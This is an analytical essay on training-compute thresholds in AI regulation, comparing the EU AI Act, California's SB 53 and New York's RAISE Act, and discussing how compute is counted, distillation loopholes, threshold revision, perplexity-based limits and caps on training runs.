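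The earliest dates now come from people who extrapolate AI's effect on research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's findings at Anthropic by forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep. Such a system could arrive well before AI that outperforms professionals in every office job, so their date and the survey's could both be right. But that would require AI to take some twenty more years to outperform professionals in the remaining jobs after AI research no longer needed people.

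## What the evidence means for compute thresholds in law

Regulators need only a rough way to pick out the models worth examining, which is a less demanding use of training compute than forecasting how much human-level AI will take. The European Union, California and New York have all written training-compute thresholds into law for this purpose. These thresholds stay fixed until someone amends them, but software keeps improving and training runs keep growing.

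### The thresholds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that puts the model on the market then has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also apply these requirements to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

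A provider can contest the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which can be before training starts. It can then submit test results, or forecasts based on scaling laws, to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot get an exemption on the basis of safety measures it has added.

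The United States had a federal compute threshold for about 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. These figures were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above that threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The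 version the legislature passed in June also applied to some distilled models, which neither California's law nor the federal order mentions.

| Law | Line (FLOP) | Includes post-training? | Includes making synthetic data? | Treatment of models built from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes | Yes, unless the data is public | A company that modifies a model takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute |
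| US order of 2023 | 10^26 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes | No rule | Later training adds to the total, but a developer must itself use 10^26 |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | No rule | No rule | Includes models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million |

### What goes into the count

The European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. A provider that generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used for safety tests, exploratory research, training any teacher model used in distillation, and making synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The Commission allows the total to be off by up to 30 percent.

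In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a narrower rule. They would count only compute that updates the final model's parameters or that produces training material tied to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from its own games. The search that produced each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from the move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. They would leave out ordinary synthetic text, because other developers can reuse it and an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote it. However, the AI Act's explanatory text includes synthetic data generation in the count, and the Commission followed it.

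The Commission's treatment of distillation leaves a large gap because a student model's official total excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose a teacher with 1 trillion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The teacher then generates 2 trillion tokens to train a student with 100 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24, so the student's official total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the EU threshold. With the teacher's training included, the total is more than 12 times the threshold. If the developer publishes the synthetic text, the generation compute no longer counts and the official total falls to 1.2 × 10^24.

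Whether a model exceeds a threshold can also depend on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3's training compute is six times the EU threshold if all its parameters are counted, but only a third of the threshold if just the active ones are. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters, and the Commission offers the simple formula only for some dense models.

The rule for modified models looks generous, since reasoning training probably brought its roughly tenfold gain for less than 20 percent more training compute. A company that gave another developer's open model the same training would stay below the one-third limit and normally have no duties as a provider. The Commission chose a relative limit so that the rule would apply equally to small and large models, and it accepts that few modifications reach the limit today.

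Another gap is that the EU's duties apply to models that a company places on the market, but some powerful models never leave the company that built them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends "placing on the market" to models used in-house for processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out why this matters. By OpenAI's account, a research model that it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

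### How many models are above the EU line

Published counts of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP conflict. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably meet this threshold, but that count seems to date from mid-2025. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* describes a rise from 12 models to more than 30 within 12 days. Developers are unlikely to have released so many models of that size in under two weeks, so the jump probably came from a different way of counting. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The number in late 2026 is therefore probably well above 33, but nobody has published a reliable figure.

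Part of the uncertainty comes from the estimates themselves. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's test scores, so an unusually efficient model appears to have used more compute than it did. These estimates also cannot show whether compute is a good guide to capability, because Epoch AI assumes that it is when making them. The Commission's count would differ again, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model.

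Forecasts agree that the number of models above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will rise steeply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. With the same staff, each person would have about three to eight models to watch. The unit could not examine every model closely, but it could still read providers' reports and choose which models to investigate.

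The Commission has considered changing the figure, but there is no public sign that it has done so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many other parts of the AI Act in July but did not change Article 51.

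### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter that regulators would use to decide which models to look at, before using other evidence to decide what the developers must do. More compute tends to bring more capability, and developers can estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run without seeing a company's code. A high threshold also exempts most universities and small companies, which can't afford to reach it.

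Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, reach the same view and add that the other available measures work less well before a model's release. They caution that compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one task, and that a little extra training can greatly improve a narrow skill. In one case, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent on a test of school mathematics with about 2 percent more compute. Small models seem to lack the broader reasoning of large ones, but a narrow skill can be dangerous by itself. The lower threshold for biological models in the 2023 US executive order reflected that concern.

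The argument from cost has weakened. OpenAI probably got nearly 10^18 FLOP per dollar when it trained GPT-4.5. At that price, a final training run of 10^25 FLOP costs a little over $10 million, and one of 10^26 FLOP costs a little over $100 million. Many companies can afford the smaller run. If the compute that chips deliver per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold each year, both costs will fall tenfold in under six years.

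The compute figures are also hard to check in practice. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the law's most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare. The complainants want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two independent estimates of compute, one based on chip use and the other on the model's size and data, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Because developers differ so much in efficiency, the second check would flag many honest companies with good methods.

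Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, distillation and extra inference compute all improve models without necessarily increasing training compute. Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and so sees little scientific basis for any particular threshold.

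One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, which did worse than Llama 3 8B, a model less than a twentieth of its size. Comparing the models by size exaggerates the problem, because Meta trained the smaller one on over four times as much text, so the gap in training compute is only about fivefold. A compute threshold set within that gap would still cover the worse model and miss the better one.

Supporters and critics of compute thresholds can both be right, depending on how far a model is from the threshold. A single developer's models can differ in efficiency by the equivalent of 41 times the compute, so a threshold sorts models near it badly. It is much better at separating a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^27. This supports using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, but not treating a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as dangerous and one trained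 with 9 × 10^24 as safe.

### How a fixed line ages

If software progress divides the compute needed for a capability by r each year, that compute falls tenfold in 1/log10(r) years. The table shows this for a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when EU lawmakers settled on that threshold.

| Software progress a year | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Compute needed in December 2026 |
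|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 × 10^22 |

The compute used in the largest training runs, by contrast, is rising. If it grows fivefold a year, these runs go from the threshold to ten times the threshold in 1.4 years and 125 times in three. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, including ones that are no longer remarkable, while newer models that are just as capable can stay below it. Epoch AI's estimates of compute and capability already show both problems.

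| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 | Yes | Yes |

By these estimates, the weakest model in the table is above both thresholds, while the strongest is below California's. The estimates do not settle any model's legal status. The one for GPT-5 could be wrong by a factor of 30, which is more than enough to put the model above 10^26. The legal totals may also be higher than Epoch AI's because they can include compute used to generate synthetic data. But this extra compute would have to add more than 70 percent to Kimi K2.5's total to put it above the EU threshold.

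Developers below the threshold are less likely to catch up through better methods alone if the gains from those methods depend on scale. For example, a new method might match the old one at 10^23 FLOP and improve faster above that point, with an exponent of 0.08 compared with 0.06 for the old method, as in the earlier example.

| Compute the old method needs | Compute the new method needs | Gain |
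|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10^23 | 1 |
| 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.2 |
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 10 |

Some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. A frontier developer can save a factor of ten, while a developer trying to match an old model of 10^25 FLOP saves a factor of about three. Rates of software progress measured while training runs were growing will therefore overstate how quickly such inventions bring a capability below the compute threshold. Better data can have the opposite effect, because filtering seems to help small runs more than large ones, which favours the developers that a threshold is most likely to miss.

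Distillation makes the problem worse. A student model can acquire abilities that first took far more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not count the teacher's training toward the student's total. But the teacher has to be trained first, and if it is above the threshold and its provider offers it in the EU, the law already covers it. A regulator could learn from the teacher what smaller models will probably be able to do some months later. Chinese models, many of them below the EU threshold by Epoch AI's estimates, have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.

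Whether the threshold works therefore depends on its purpose, which Erben and colleagues list as unsettled. If the purpose is to learn early what the most advanced models can do, missing a model that catches up later matters little. If it is to apply the same safeguards to every model with a dangerous ability, a compute threshold will fail more often each year, because a model that can help with a cyberattack is just as dangerous when it was trained with less compute.

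### Revising the number

Both purposes require regular revision of the threshold, but in opposite directions. To keep catching the capabilities that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10^23, assuming threefold software progress a year. To keep the threshold the same distance behind the frontier, the Commission would have to raise it to about 1.3 × 10^27, more than 3,000 times the lower figure, assuming fivefold annual growth in compute.

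The lower figure would be hard to use because developers now train small models for so long that it would cover many weak models along with the few efficient ones it was meant for. The European Commission's guidelines list an unnamed language model with only 1.7 billion parameters that took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. A model that small would not rank among the most advanced of 2023. The lower figure would also be close to 10^23, the threshold the Commission uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

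Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want the law to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they judged that the 10^25 threshold already caught older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But by Epoch AI's estimate, a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-5, which was one of the best models in the world when it was released. Epoch AI also projects that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, far more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to cover.

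Their other suggestion, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, would adjust automatically. Grok 4 is the largest, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, just low enough to include GPT-5. Hooker also prefers a relative threshold, such as a top percentage of models, to a fixed number. A relative threshold fits the AI Act well, because the Act's underlying test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects that level to change over time. But one company's very large run could raise the threshold above its rivals' models, and developers cannot plan a two-year project around a threshold that depends on what others do.

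California's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes, which the legislature can adopt or ignore. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, but has no deadline for deciding whether to do so. Giving a regulator both a fixed review date and the power to make changes would keep the threshold up to date better than either approach.

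### Other triggers

The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute, including its test results, its data and how many people use it. The Commission could use this power for a model like Kimi K2.5, and providers of weaker models can contest the compute-based presumption to have them exempted. But each decision takes staff time and evidence, and the internal note that prioritised the threshold review listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items to postpone. Designation works for a few exceptions, though it would be slow if most capable new models needed it.

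Triggers based on the developer avoid having to measure each model. When OpenAI moved from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, its total spending on AI research would have been a better signal than the size of its latest training run, because probably only the final run shrank. Developer-based triggers would also cover models that a company doesn't release. But they can miss a small company with a strong model. California's revenue test, for example, exempts a young developer with little revenue from the law's heavier duties, even if its model is as capable as the leading companies' models. Such a test works best alongside a test of the model, as in California.

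Tested capability is closest to what lawmakers care about. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its training compute. But tests can't warn anyone before training, and a poor result may only mean that the testers failed to find what the model can do. Better prompts, tools or longer answers can reveal an ability months after release. A regulator can therefore use compute to decide who must test, and the results to decide which safeguards to require. The European Commission has the powers for the second step. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists demands for access to a model, orders to reduce risks, removal from the market, and fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

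On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They suggest a different measure of progress, perplexity, which was Pachocki's idea. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, and a model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones.

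A limit on perplexity would avoid one weakness of a limit on FLOP, which needs revising whenever pretraining becomes more efficient. If a better architecture reaches the same loss with a tenth of the FLOP, the perplexity stays the same.

In his reply of December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave the company's figures and offered to work together on measurement, but doubted that perplexity was the right measure. Perplexity does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so he expects a limit on it to push companies towards more of that training. He also thinks companies could game it easily.

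A company could game a perplexity threshold with a small change to its model. By the corrected scaling formula, if it holds that far, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP ends with a perplexity of 6.54, and lowering that by 1 percent takes about 2.7 times the compute. A company that made its model 1 percent worse at predicting the reference text, perhaps by leaving similar text out of the training data, could therefore hide most of the effect of nearly tripling its compute. FLOP counts go out of date faster than perplexity, but they are much harder to distort by such small changes. For a law that has to work across companies that do not trust one another, I would keep the FLOP count as the trigger and ask for perplexity as supporting evidence.

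### Caps on training runs

A cap forbids training runs above a certain size, while a reporting trigger only attaches duties to them, so setting a cap at the wrong level does more harm. A cap set too low prevents useful work, whereas a trigger set too low creates paperwork. If a trigger misses a dangerous model, the regulator can still designate it later. A cap is meant only to prevent such models from being built, and it fails if developers can build them with less compute than the cap allows.

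*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and therefore calls for a ban on some AI research, which its authors admit is controversial. How long the cap would remain effective without the ban depends on how fast software improves when runs cannot grow. Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers would need to become 5.8 times as efficient to train an equally capable model under the cap.

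| Software progress a year | Basis for the rate | Time until the cap allows a model like Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for all software progress | 9 months |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's estimate for pretraining | 1.6 years |
| 1.3-fold | A guess for the core learning algorithm | 6.7 years |
| 1.17-fold | Scale-independent changes in small experiments | 11 years |

Forethought argues that the slower rates deserve more weight than the proposal gives them. If most past gains came from methods that work better at larger scale, a cap would also stop much of the software progress that would undermine it, so there would be less need to ban research. The argument is weaker for a reporting trigger, because training runs above the trigger keep growing and developers keep finding methods that work better at that scale.

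The two slowest rates leave out better data and post-training, so they are probably too low to forecast progress under a real cap. A cap would also give developers strong reasons to look for methods that work at small scale, which few companies have needed while they could buy more chips. About half of the pretraining innovations Barnett studied would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2 took. A cap on training would also leave inference unrestricted, so developers could partly make up for weaker models by running them for longer.

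Distillation affects caps differently from triggers. A trigger allows developers to train ever larger teacher models, whose abilities then spread to models below the threshold. A strict cap prevents new, larger teachers, so distillation can spread only abilities that existing models already have. Some of those models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and have downloadable weights, and a cap on new training would not remove them.

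The opposite policy would let compute grow while slowing the search for better algorithms. Forethought cites one such plan, *AI 2040*, under which training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Scale dependence makes this policy much harder to enforce than a cap on compute. At frontier scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would need little judgement to notice. Larger runs would make the next such invention easier to find, even if fewer people were allowed to look for it.
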